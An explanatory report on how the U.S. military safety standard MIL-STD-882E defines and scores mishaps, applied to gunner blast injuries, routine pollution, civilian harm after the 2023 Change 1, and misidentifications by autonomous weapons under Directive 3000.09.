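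The department may not have enough industrial hygiene staff to track individual exposure. In August 2026, the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had urged the department to assess how many such staff it needs for the work. The department replied that its health agency had recently done such an assessment and found that more staff were needed, but that hiring them would depend on future funding.

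### The health hazard analysis

System safety covers blast injuries mainly through Task 207, the health hazard analysis in DoD's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). Under the task's own definition, a health hazard is a condition inherent to using, maintaining, storing, moving or disposing of equipment that can harm personnel by exposing them to physiological stresses. The definition doesn't require an unplanned event, and the harms it covers include death, injury, acute or chronic illness, disability and reduced job performance.

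A contractor who performs the task has to describe and quantify the potential for blast overpressure by estimating the pressure change, how quickly it arrives and how often it occurs. The contractor calculates blast levels before the design is final, measures them on prototypes, and estimates how many people the system will expose over its life. The analysis also has to cover the limitations of protective equipment, including its weight and comfort, which affect whether soldiers keep it on.

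Under *JOTP 01100130*, an ordnance test procedure, engineers measure the blast by fixing the weapon in a firing stand at its normal elevation, away from other structures. They place pressure sensors and microphones at the operator's head position and around the weapon, then fire it. These readings give the pressure from a shot in the open, so a team that fires from inside a room may be exposed to higher pressure.

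The contractor then gives each health hazard a risk assessment code from the ordinary matrix. As an invented example, suppose a new shoulder-fired weapon leaves 3 gunners in 100 with a permanent partial disability over a career in which each fires 1,000 rounds. A permanent partial disability has severity 2, and a probability of 3 × 10⁻² per career is level B, so the code is 2B and the risk is High.

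Dividing by the number of rounds would give 3 × 10⁻⁵ per round, which is code 2D and a Medium risk. That would be misleading, because no single round causes the disability. When damage builds up over years, its probability has to be calculated over the whole period of exposure. This requires data that a new weapon can't supply, and the NDIA briefing on probability lists doubtful data as a weakness of numerical estimates. Task 207 partly addresses this problem by directing contractors to exposure records from comparable older systems.

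The analysis has to come early, while engineers can still lengthen the tube, change the propellant or let the gunner fire from a distance. Once a weapon is in service, stand-off distances and ear protection may be the only measures left, and they are in the least effective class in the order of precedence for mitigation.

The task's definition includes reduced job performance as a harm, but the severity table doesn't mention it. If a gunner's reactions have slowed but he has no diagnosis and misses no work, the analyst can score his condition as Negligible at most, unless the analyst first classifies it as an illness.

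### Whether "unplanned" allows this

Read strictly, MIL-STD-882E's general definition of hazard doesn't cover crew injuries from planned firing, because it requires an unplanned event and the crew planned every shot. Being too close to the muzzle might count as the unplanned part for a loader, but not for the gunner of a shoulder-fired weapon, because the designers put the gunner's head beside the tube.

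A better argument rests on the hazard entry, where the department added "(i.e. mishap)" after "unplanned event or series of events". If the bracket means that the two expressions are equivalent, the separate definition of mishap should settle what counts, and that definition requires only that the harm be unintentional. Brain injury from routine firing meets it. The severity table supports this argument because it includes occupational illness, which often comes from ordinary work. Rodriguez's explanation that the drafters added "unplanned" to stress what mishaps typically are also supports it.

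Task 207 gives stronger support for including planned firing. It covers conditions inherent to the use of a weapon, which are present whenever someone uses it correctly, and it names blast overpressure. Lawyers generally let a specific provision prevail over a general one, so a contractor who has agreed to perform the task would struggle to argue that planned firing falls outside it.

But Task 207 is optional, while the general definitions are mandatory. If the contract orders no tasks, a contractor could argue from the literal wording of the definitions that blast injuries don't belong in the hazard log. The bracket and the severity table make that a weak argument, but the government can avoid the dispute by ordering Task 207.

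### How pollution entered the definition of mishap

Pollution raised the same difficulty on a larger scale, because much of it comes from systems that are working properly. An engine emits exhaust on every flight, and washing the engine produces wastewater. If a mishap has to be an accident, an environmental engineer can score the risk from a burst fuel tank but not from the exhaust.

The department's acquisition instruction nevertheless already required the standard's method for environmental, safety and occupational health risks together, according to *Environmental Hazard Analysis, Task 210, Draft Revision to MIL-STD-882D* by Forbes (2010), an Air Force official. Forbes wrote that one aim of the revision was to make the standard "more user friendly for the environmental engineer".

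The draft that he presented in 2010 began by defining a mishap as "an unplanned event or series of events" with harmful results. A second sentence extended the term to negative environmental impacts "from planned and unplanned events and accidents". Together, the two sentences classified some planned events as unplanned. Later slides from the U.S. Air Force repeated this contradictory wording.

By May 2012 the drafters had removed it by changing "unplanned" to "unintentional" and limiting the second sentence to planned events. This makes it more likely that they changed the word to fix the sentence on pollution, rather than because of a decision about weapons or crews.

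According to Rodriguez, the working group also removed the words "that violates law or regulation" from the severity descriptions for environmental damage. A programme may therefore have to score the damage from a discharge even if it has a permit for it.

### What Task 210 requires

The government can order a contractor to apply the definition through Task 210, the environmental hazard analysis. The contractor must examine the whole life of the system, including operating noise, emissions to air and water, and hazardous substances released during "routine maintenance and operation". The task lists inadvertent releases separately. Environmental hazards then go through the same process as other hazards.

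If a hazard involves pollution, the hazard tracking system should also record the pollutant, its sources, any special controls and the quantity or rate produced in normal operation. For hazardous materials, DoD also asks for separate estimates of the materials that normal use will generate and those that "mishaps" will generate. Under the standard's own definition, environmental damage from normal use is already a mishap, so the word seems to have slipped back into its ordinary sense here.

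Forbes (2010), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, worked through an example from the T-56 turboprop engine. Its compressor blades had a plating of nickel and cadmium, a toxic metal, and routine washing carried cadmium into the waste water even if no part failed. He scored the initial risk as 2B, or High, because of possible fines, legal liability and illness from contaminated drinking water.

The first mitigation required every facility to capture and treat all the wash water. That brought the code to 3C (Medium), and the programme manager accepted the risk on condition that a later upgrade eliminated the hazard. The second mitigation was a set of aluminium blades, which had no cadmium to wash off. This eliminated the hazard, so the probability level became F.

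The first reduction is open to question. Forbes's own slides state that severity generally doesn't change unless engineers change the design, and capturing the water did not change the blades. If the severity had stayed at 2, the code would have been 2C. In the 2012 matrix that is a Serious risk, which the programme executive office, rather than the programme manager, has to accept.

Forbes also marked the hazard "Closed" after the first mitigation, although the engines were still shedding cadmium. The final standard dropped the older concept of "residual mishap risk", which Rodriguez said had encouraged programmes to close hazards and stop looking for further reductions. An open entry is more accurate for a system that pollutes each time somebody uses it.

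### Scoring a harm that is certain to happen

In the engine example, the letter B stands for a probability below one in ten, but washing a cadmium-plated blade presumably releases some cadmium every time. The B makes sense only if it refers to a later consequence of the release, such as a fine or contaminated drinking water.

That is also the better reading of the standard, which defines probability as the likelihood of a mishap. For pollution from a planned event, the mishap is the environmental impact and not the event. If the release is certain, its probability is 1, and the calculation becomes:

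probability of impact = 1 × probability that the release causes the impact

A firing range is a fuller example, again with invented figures. Each shot from a howitzer leaves one gram of unburnt propellant on the ground in front of the gun. Crews fire 20,000 rounds a year from the same positions for 20 years, which leaves 400 kilograms of residue. The residue is certain to be there, but its effects depend on the soil, the rainfall and the depth of the groundwater.

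| Outcome within 20 years | Severity | Assumed probability | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some residue stays in the surface soil and does minimal damage. | 4 | 1 | 4A | Medium |
| The army has to dig out and replace the soil for $400,000. | 3 | 0.3 | 3A | Serious |
| Residue reaches groundwater, and treatment cleans it for $6 million. | 2 | 0.02 | 2B | High |
| Residue permanently spoils a major source of groundwater. | 1 | 0.0005 | 1D | Serious |

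Of the four outcomes, the certain one has the lowest risk level, and one with a 2 per cent chance has the highest. If an analyst recorded only the certain outcome, the programme manager would have just a Medium risk to accept. Recording all four would also require the component acquisition executive to decide whether to accept the risk of groundwater contamination.

Cost can also change the severity category, because monetary loss includes clean-up, liabilities and known fines. If treating the groundwater cost $12 million instead of $6 million, the category would become 1, the same as for an irreversible impact, even though the treatment worked.

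The matrix is less informative about harms that are certain or nearly so. Level A covers every probability of one in ten or higher, so a 15 per cent chance and a certainty get the same letter. Its description for a whole fleet is "continuously experienced". If a cleaner propellant halved the residue and cut the chance of having to replace the soil from 30 to 15 per cent, the code would still be 3A. A harm that is certain can't be rated below Medium, however small it is, and while it remains certain or nearly so, only a move to a lower severity category will lower its code.

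For routine pollution, the quantities in the hazard tracking system are often more useful than the code. An engineer can see that 400 kilograms has become 200 even when the matrix shows no change. A programme can also write a prohibition into the design without scoring the hazard. Forbes's examples were pollution prevention goals and avoiding ozone-depleting substances or hexavalent chrome, a toxic chromium compound used in coatings.

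### Whether the exception confirms the rule

The blast injury and cadmium cases show that engineers can use the method to score harm from a system working normally, if the people who write the standard or the contract decide that they should. They could use the existing matrix and risk acceptance procedure once the definition of a mishap included the harm. For pollution, they also had to decide which outcome the probability described.

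The sentence on pollution can also be read as evidence for a narrower standard. Lawyers often treat an express exception as confirmation of a general rule. If "mishap" already covered planned events, the department would have had no reason to add a sentence about them. It added one only for environmental impacts, so on this reading the standard excludes all other harm from planned events.

This argument is persuasive for a weapon's intended effect. The drafters were writing for programmes that build bombs, yet they extended "mishap" to planned events only for environmental harm. When the department wanted the standard to cover civilian harm in 2023, it again made an express amendment.

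The counter-reading is much weaker for crew injuries. In the 2010 draft, the sentence on pollution was an exception, because the sentence before it still required an unplanned event. After the drafters replaced "unplanned" with "unintentional", unwanted pollution from planned events was a mishap even without the pollution sentence. They kept the sentence, perhaps as a precaution, because someone might argue that a known discharge is intentional. Its presence is therefore poor evidence that they meant to exclude a gunner's brain injury, especially since Task 207 directs contractors to measure the blast that could cause it.

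The sentence also covers more than its purpose required, because it includes negative environmental impacts from planned events even when they are intentional. If a crew bombs a fuel depot to destroy it and the oil runs into a river, the pollution is a mishap under this wording, but the deaths of the guards are not. Even the damage from a herbicide that an army sprays to kill a forest would count. The drafters almost certainly didn't mean this, since they were trying to help engineers assess exhaust and waste water, but they wrote no exemption for deliberate environmental damage.

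## Civilians harmed by a weapon that works: the 2023 change to the standard

Suppose a crew fires a missile at an enemy command post on the ground floor of a block of flats. The missile works as designed, hits the right room and kills six officers, but the blast also brings down a wall on a family of four next door. The strike may still be lawful, because the law of war allows an attack on a military objective if the civilian harm the commander expects is not excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates.

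Under MIL-STD-882E, the officers' deaths get no risk score because the crew intended the strike to kill them. The family's deaths are a mishap if they count as "unintentional", but people who agree on every fact of the strike can disagree about whether they do.

### Intended harm and foreseen harm

In the narrow sense, a person intends a harm if it is his goal or his means to that goal. If he expects a harm but has no use for it, he only foresees it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the plan would have succeeded without the harm. The strike would have failed if the officers had survived, but it would have succeeded just as well if the family had been away for the weekend, so the attacker did not intend the family's deaths.

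Thomas Aquinas used this distinction in the thirteenth century to defend killing an attacker in self-defence. Later Catholic theologians developed it into the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause, as a side effect, harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose. Similarly, the law of war forbids any attack directed at civilians but requires commanders to weigh the expected deaths of civilians near a lawful target.

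The usual objection is that an attacker can describe his aim so narrowly that almost no death counts as intended. The crew could claim that it only wanted the command post out of action and would have been happy for the officers to leave unhurt. Criminal courts limit such claims by considering what the person knew. In English law, for example, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew it was virtually certain to follow from his act.

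If "unintentional" means "not aimed at", the family's deaths are a mishap whatever the commander knew. If it means "not knowingly caused", they are a mishap only if he didn't know the family was in the flat. Better surveillance would then reduce the number of mishaps even if just as many people died, which is odd for a safety measure and a good reason to prefer "not aimed at".

Most real cases lie in between. A commander who thinks there is a one in three chance that somebody is home does not know that anyone will die, and the standard sets no probability above which a death counts as intended.

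### Whether the family's deaths are a mishap

Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, compare military safety standards with those for cars in *Managing Inherent Risk*. They take the inclusive view, reading "mishap" as harm that designers and operators do not intend. Their example is a ground-based air defence system placed among civilians. When its missile destroys an incoming target, debris will inevitably fall and may damage property or injure people. They class this and other collateral damage as unintended harm, so on their view a side effect can be certain and still be unintended.

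Braun and colleagues want developers to reduce such harm to a tolerable level, which may differ between war and peace. They leave military decisions and the law of armed conflict to govern harm to the attacker. They also count the harm the attacker would do if nobody stopped him, because without it there would be little reason to accept harm from debris. In an invented example, an undefended attack on a power station would kill 20 people on average and debris would kill one person in every 50 interceptions, so the balance would strongly favour firing. Braun and colleagues concede that the risk from an attacker is extremely hard to calculate. They also repeat a warning from research on automated cars that a good overall balance can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions, for example if debris always fell on the same district.

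The main difficulty with scoring deaths on the target is that a weapon's owner doesn't want fewer hits. This reading avoids that difficulty because the owner usually wants fewer civilian deaths.

Programmes have to treat duds as hazards, even though duds injure far more people on farmland than in a desert. The harm from a bomb that works also depends on location, and the same bomb may kill nobody in a desert and thirty people in a market. An engineer could object that the number of civilians near a target depends on the commander and not on the design, but that objection would apply equally to duds.

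The definition of a hazard is harder to satisfy, because it refers to an unplanned event and the crew planned the explosion. But the argument from "(i.e. mishap)" that places crew injuries from planned firing under the definition applies here too. So on the wording alone, the family's deaths are probably a mishap.

That reading would put the ordinary blast of nearly every large weapon into the hazard log, and few contractors will volunteer for it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard's definitions in the cheapest way. They conclude that people who write standards should spell out what they mean. The Department of Defense amended MIL-STD-882E to protect civilians but did not settle whether this reading applies.

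### How Change 1 came about

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* on 25 August 2022. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes it as a plan to create new institutions and processes for reducing civilian harm during operations. Most of the plan's 11 objectives concern matters that have little to do with warhead design, such as doctrine, investigations, staffing and work with allies.

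Action 4.k was an exception. It directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to update MIL-STD-882E so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that help mitigate civilian harm. The plan gave three examples. "Render safe" means making a weapon unable to explode. A "pre-planned post-launch abort" lets the crew call off an attack after firing, for instance by sending the missile to a spot chosen in advance. "Scalable yield" lets the crew choose how large the explosion will be.

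The update was due by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September 2023. The Air Force maintains the standard. According to Hales, it finished a draft in June, received comments on 14 July and resolved them in August. The department issued the change on 27 September. A technical group had meanwhile begun reviewing the whole standard for gaps, so the drafters had reason to keep this amendment small.

### What the department added

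The amendment put civilian harm in four places.

| Place | 2012 text | Added by Change 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword, on the department's aims | Protecting personnel and property from accidental harm | "mitigating risk of civilian harm" |
| Foreword, on who should use the method | Safety professionals, fire protection engineers, occupational health professionals and environmental engineers | People who plan civilian harm mitigation and response |
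| Definitions | No entry | A definition of civilian harm |
| Requirements that a programme should identify | Examples such as insensitive munitions and pollution prevention | Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response requirements |

The new wording that Hales quotes does not mention render safe, abort or scalable yield. Action 4.k called for particular kinds of feature in safety reviews, but the published text refers only generally to requirements.

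The two official accounts disagree about where the last addition is. Hales puts it in paragraph 4.3.1.b, while DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, put it in 4.4.1.b. Hales is almost certainly right, because in the Department of Defense's 2012 contents list 4.3.1 is headed "Document the system safety approach" and 4.4.1 is headed "Software assessments", where requirements on noise and pollution would be out of place.

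The definitions of mishap and hazard appear to be unchanged, as does the severity table. Neither official account lists a change to any of them. Koopman and Widen reproduce definitions from the amended text, and the one for mishap still includes the words "unintentional death".

### The new definition

The amended standard defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to or destruction of objects that are not military objectives, "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities". The definition does not depend on whether the harm was planned or intended, so it includes the family in the flat regardless of what the commander meant or knew.

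Some events are both mishaps and civilian harm, while others are only one or the other. If a bomb falls from its rack and kills a handler in uniform, the death is a mishap but not civilian harm. If a missile's fin breaks in combat and the missile hits a school, the deaths are both. During a peacetime exercise, the same broken fin would cause only a mishap, because there are no hostilities. The department's later policy instruction, which DeLuca and Vega quote, drops the phrase about hostilities and so has a wider scope.

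A second sentence extends the department's efforts, as far as practicable, to other adverse effects on civilians and on the services and systems that civilian life depends on. In a keynote to systems engineers on civilian harm, Mahanty (2024) listed clean water, sanitation, food, shelter, electricity and fuel among these services, along with the staff and supplies that keep them running. He argued that engineers must treat the civilian environment as a system of systems because urban services are interconnected. A missile that destroys one transformer without hurting anyone may stop the pumps that supply a hospital.

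The severity table has no good way to grade such effects. DeLuca and Vega count displacement, loss of livelihood and loss of access to essential goods as effects of civilian harm. An analyst could put a price on the transformer, but no row in the table covers 5,000 people who have to leave their homes because the water has stopped.

The foreword is also ambiguous. It applies the word "accidental" to harm to personnel and property but not to civilian harm, which suggests that the drafters wanted to include civilian deaths from weapons that work. Yet they wrote of the "risk" of civilian harm, and the standard defines risk only in terms of mishaps. Even a clear foreword would not settle the matter, because the foreword is not a mandatory part of the standard.

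### A requirement instead of a score

The addition that affects an engineer's work is in paragraph 4.3.1.b, which now includes requirements on civilian harm among its examples of requirements that may apply to a system. The engineer has to identify and document the requirements that do apply, both those prescribed by others and those he derives from them. He then has to make sure that they are written into the system's specifications and passed on to subcontractors and suppliers.

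Meeting a requirement is a different obligation from assessing a hazard. When a hazard is assessed, an official has to accept the remaining risk and the programme has to keep monitoring it. A requirement sets a threshold, and once tests show that the weapon meets it, nobody has to look for further ways to reduce the risk to civilians or formally accept the risk that remains.

A requirement can still protect people better than a score. An official can accept a High risk by signing for it, but a weapon that misses a requirement fails its specification, and the buyer has to change the specification or grant a waiver. Koopman and Widen propose defining safety itself as meeting a set of such constraints, with sufficient risk reduction as only one of them. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject those cars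 despite the lower overall risk, and a separate limit on pedestrian deaths would make the reason explicit.

Civilians near a target are in a similar position to those pedestrians. The weapon's future users have a say in accepting its higher risks, but nobody in the process represents the people who live next to the target. Braun and colleagues note that the groups who bear the risk of defence systems may not be the ones who make the decisions. A fixed limit in the specification would protect those groups without relying on the official who accepts the risk to give their lives enough weight.

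Paragraph 4.3.1.b, however, requires a programme to find existing requirements and sets no such limit itself, so its effect depends on whether users and policy officials write any requirements. The standard also doesn't make the safety engineer responsible for civilian harm. In the 2012 foreword, the department said it did not intend to make system safety staff responsible for hazards in "other functional disciplines", and the amended foreword names civilian harm planning as one of them.

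### Scalable yield, worked through

The radius at which a blast reaches a given pressure is proportional to the cube root of the amount of explosive. If a warhead uses an eighth of its charge, that radius is halved and the area inside it falls to a quarter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead explodes with the force of 100 kilograms of TNT at its full setting and 12.5 kilograms at its low one. The lethal radius is 40 metres at full and 20 at low. Civilians are spread evenly around the target, one to every 500 square metres, and everyone within the radius dies. Real blasts are less regular, and fragments can kill much farther out, but this simple model shows how the process treats each kind of death.

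| | Full setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive force (TNT) | 100 kg | 12.5 kg |
| Lethal radius | 40 m | 20 m |
| Lethal area | About 5,000 m² | About 1,250 m² |
| Expected civilian deaths | 10 | 2.5 |

A user who wanted this feature might require a low setting whose lethal radius stays within 20 metres in at least 95 of every 100 firings. The engineer would record the requirement, put it in the specification, pass the relevant part to the fuze maker, and check it with test firings. None of these steps would need a risk assessment code.

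The feature also introduces a hazard, because the selector can fail. Suppose that once in 2,000 uses the crew chooses the low setting and gets the full explosion. Nobody planned an explosion of that size or wanted the extra deaths, so the event is a mishap on any reading. Its severity is 1 and its probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per use, which is level D. Code 1D is a Serious risk, and the programme executive office has to accept it.

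This fault adds an average of 7.5 civilian deaths in every 2,000 strikes, or about 0.004 per strike. When the selector works, the weapon is expected to kill 2.5 civilians per strike at its low setting. If the analyst treats those deaths as outside the definition of mishap, the hazard log covers less than 0.2 per cent of the civilian deaths expected at that setting. If he treats them as mishaps, the code is 1A and the risk is High, even though the engineers have already cut the toll by three-quarters.

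An abort function has a similar effect on the log. If an operator sees a child near the target and orders the missile away, the strike is no longer planned. If the missile then fails to divert and explodes where the crew first aimed it, the explosion is a mishap, although it would have been an intended effect a few seconds earlier.

Neither feature guarantees that fewer civilians will die over a whole campaign. With a low setting available, a commander may approve strikes he would otherwise have called off, and in this example four strikes at the low setting kill as many civilians as one at the full setting. A smaller explosion may also leave the target standing, so the crew has to fire again. The designer can't control either problem through the warhead, because both depend on the rules that commanders follow. A requirement for scalable yield can therefore only be part of a policy on civilian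 harm.

### The policy after the amendment

The wider policy became a standing instruction on 21 December 2023, three months after Change 1. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures across the department, in line with a provision that Congress passed for fiscal year 2019. The department also set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to provide analysis and training to commands and the armed services. According to DeLuca and Vega, its tasks include advising on policies, regulations and standards, so a programme office could ask it what to require of a new warhead.

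In 2025 the department cut the staff and budget for this work. The Center's report to Congress, the Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations*, covers the year to 30 September 2024, before the cuts. The department filed the report because a statute requires it, and used the name "Department of War", which it adopted in September 2025, at least 11 months after the period covered. In the report, the department still repeated the policy that protecting civilians is "fundamentally consistent" with the effective use of force.

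The cuts did not amend MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current text, and a contractor whose contract cites it must still identify any requirements on civilian harm and pass them to its suppliers. But other officials have to write those requirements, and the department has cut the staff whose job was to advise them. If a programme office prescribes none and the engineers derive none, the contractor can comply with the paragraph by recording that none apply.

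## An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target

When a crew fires a missile at a command post, a person has chosen the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once someone activates them, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." If such a weapon destroys a school bus instead of a troop carrier, nobody aimed at the bus, and every part of the weapon may have been working.

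### Unintended engagements, failures and mishaps

The directive calls this an unintended engagement, which it defines as force used against people or property that US "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage, meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't specify whose intention decides whether a harm is unintentional. The directive does, and it disregards what the manufacturer or the enemy intended. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries would manipulate these weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). Suppose an enemy disguises the bus as a troop carrier so that an American weapon will hit it. The attack is an unintended engagement because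 the commander doesn't want the deaths, even though the enemy does.

The "or" in "commanders or operators" leaves one case unclear. If a commander rules out trucks and an operator adds them to the target list anyway, the operator intended the attack and the commander did not. The second half of the definition refers to the commander's intent, which suggests that the commander's intent should prevail.

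The 2012 edition of the directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, mentioned only operators and required the force to result in damage. The current text doesn't require damage. If a missile homes in on a friendly ship and misses, the shot is now an unintended engagement, but it isn't a mishap because it harmed nothing.

"Failure" is a broader term. It covers any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, and any inability to perform "as intended or designed". The list of possible causes includes coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this list was repeated from the 2012 edition.

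The table applies the three terms to an armed drone that an operator has sent to find and destroy enemy tanks.

| Event | Failure? | Unintended engagement? | Mishap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone destroys an enemy tank. | No | No | No |
| It destroys an ambulance that its software classed as a tank. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It fires at the ambulance and misses, and nothing is harmed. | Yes | Yes | No |
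| It flies past an enemy tank without attacking. | Yes | No | No |
| It slides off a badly loaded trailer and breaks a handler's leg. | No | No | Yes |
| It destroys an enemy tank, and a fragment kills a farmer, within the collateral damage the commander accepted. | No | No | Probably |

A drone that never fired would have no unintended engagements. The definition of minimising failures therefore specifies reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and rules out the reading that a weapon should never engage. It sets no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

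The directive also supports reading "unintentional" to exclude a weapon's intended effects from mishaps. Its definition of weapon system safety rules refers to "unintended death or injury" and repeats "unintended" before both damage to equipment and damage to the environment. In MIL-STD-882E, readers have to infer that "unintentional" applies to the whole list.

### Three meanings of "working as designed"

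After an attack on the wrong target, a manufacturer may claim that the weapon worked as designed. That could mean any of three things:

- **As built:** no part is broken, and the weapon matches its drawings.
- **As specified:** the weapon meets its written requirements.
- **As wanted:** the weapon did what its user meant it to do.

A drone with a cracked lens is not working as built. If a drone's software is right only 91 per cent of the time and the contract requires 98 per cent, the drone is not working as specified, even if every part is sound.

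A weapon can also pass both of these tests and still kill the wrong people. In a hypothetical case, a contract requires a weapon to find and attack one model of enemy tank inside an area that the operator marks on a map. The operator marks a valley, and the weapon finds a tank of that model there and destroys it. Allied soldiers had captured the tank two days earlier and were driving it back to their lines. The weapon has no defect and meets every requirement, but the operator wanted to destroy enemy tanks, and this was no longer one.

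The attack is an unintended engagement and a mishap. It is also a failure in the directive's sense, because the weapon did not perform as intended. If a malfunction means a departure from specified behaviour, the attack is not one, so an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will find nothing wrong with the weapon.

The operator of an autonomous weapon may never see the object it attacks. He intends to attack whatever fits a description, such as "enemy tanks in this valley", and the engineers have to turn that description into features a sensor can detect. A sensor can detect a tank's shape but may not be able to detect that the tank has changed ownership. The directive requires a weapon to stop, or to request input from the operator, if it can't complete an engagement in line with its commander's and operator's intentions. This requirement helps only where the developers have given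 the software some way to detect the problem.

They could add a requirement that the weapon check for a friendly radio beacon before firing. The same attack would then breach the specification if the tank carried a beacon. Each such requirement brings the specification closer to what users want, but nobody can list every situation in advance.

Military leaders tend to describe the goal in terms of what users want. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

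### A recogniser that meets its requirement

In another invented example, a contract requires a drone's target recogniser to reach 98 per cent precision, meaning that 98 of every 100 objects it classes as targets must be targets. The drone attacks whatever the recogniser classes as a target. The recogniser meets the requirement exactly, so about 10 of 500 engagements hit the wrong thing, and each of those can kill someone.

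Nobody planned any of the ten attacks or could have named the victims beforehand, but whoever wrote the requirement accepted a rate that made about ten such attacks likely. If "unintentional" means "not aimed at", the deaths are still unintentional, because the mission would have gone better without them. All ten attacks are therefore mishaps as well as unintended engagements.

A death is severity category 1 and a probability of 2 per cent is level B, so the risk assessment code is 1B and the risk is High. The component acquisition executive must accept that risk before the drone enters service. A test report showing 98 per cent precision satisfies the contract but does not replace that decision. If the programme office treats the hazard as closed once the drone passes the test, no official will have accepted the risk.

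The 2 per cent is a probability per engagement, and other units of exposure give different results. The table assumes that for each engagement the recogniser examines 200 objects and the drone flies for 40 hours.

| Unit of exposure | Probability of a wrong engagement | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object examined | 0.0001 | 1D | Serious |
| One flight hour | 0.0005 | 1D | Serious |
| One engagement | 0.02 | 1B | High |
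| Life of one drone (50 engagements) | 0.64 | 1A | High |
| Campaign of 500 engagements | Over 0.999 | 1A | High |

The last two probabilities are the chance of at least one error in n engagements, 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If the programme counts flight hours, the risk falls to Serious and the programme executive office can accept it instead. More hours of patrolling without an engagement would make the drone look even safer, but it would attack just as many wrong targets.

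MIL-STD-882E describes probability over the life of one item. A drone that survives 50 engagements therefore gets a worse code than a single-use missile with the same recogniser. The probability per engagement is more useful to a commander, who has to decide whether to allow an engagement.

Better software may not change the risk level. At 99.8 per cent precision, the expected number of wrong engagements falls from ten to one, but the code is 1C, which is still High. The risk drops to Serious only below one error in 1,000 engagements. To show an error rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, the programme would need about 3,000 test engagements without an error.

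Precision also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the acceptance test used 1,000 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, and the recogniser flagged 98 per cent of the tanks and 2 per cent of the rest:

precision = 980 / (980 + 20) = 98 per cent

In a valley with 100 tanks and 1,900 civilian vehicles, the same software flags 98 tanks and 38 civilian vehicles:

precision = 98 / (98 + 38) = 72 per cent

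About 140 of 500 engagements would then be wrong, and the risk code would be 1A even when probability is measured per engagement, although the software has not changed since it passed. A precision requirement therefore means little unless it also specifies the mix of objects. The directive partly addresses this by requiring, before fielding, a monitoring regime that can identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures.

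### What the software control categories measure

The code above describes the whole hazard. To assess the recogniser's own contribution, the Department of Defense uses the five software control categories in MIL-STD-882E. Analysts combine the category with severity to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. The table shows the same recogniser in five different jobs, all with severity 1.

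| Category | Authority of the software | Example job for the recogniser | Safety work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for a person or device to intervene safely | Selects a target and fires at once | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | Selects a target and fires after a delay in which a separate system can stop the shot | The same |
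| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that somebody or something else must complete, with independent safeguards | Proposes a target that an operator must confirm and a separate device must check | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing |
| 4 Influential | Provides safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Sorts old photographs for a planner | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
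| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and provides no safety information | Counts vehicles for a report after an exercise | None |

The quality of the recogniser's decisions does not affect its category. A recogniser that fires the weapon with no chance of intervention is in category 1 whether its precision is 60 per cent or 99.9 per cent. This is reasonable because engineers know the software's authority from the design, often before anyone has written the code, while they learn how good its decisions are from the testing that the category requires.

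The method suits conventional software better than machine learning. Category 1 work includes analysing the code, which can reveal a wrong formula or a missing check. A learned recogniser's behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights that a training program has adjusted using many example images, so an engineer can read every line of the surrounding code without discovering that the recogniser confuses ambulances with tanks. Testing on images can reveal this error, but only if the test set includes ambulances.

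The category also depends on how people use the software. An operator who confirms proposals every few seconds may stop checking them, which gives a category 3 recogniser nearly the authority of one in category 1. Bloomberg reported that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the military puts the doctrine into practice, a recogniser could move up a category without any change to its software.

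Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E use the words "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous under the directive even if an operator can override it, but the override might put its software in MIL-STD-882E's category 2, semi-autonomous. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator chose its target, but if nobody can stop it after launch, its guidance software could belong in the standard's category 1, autonomous.

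### Current guidance on machine learning

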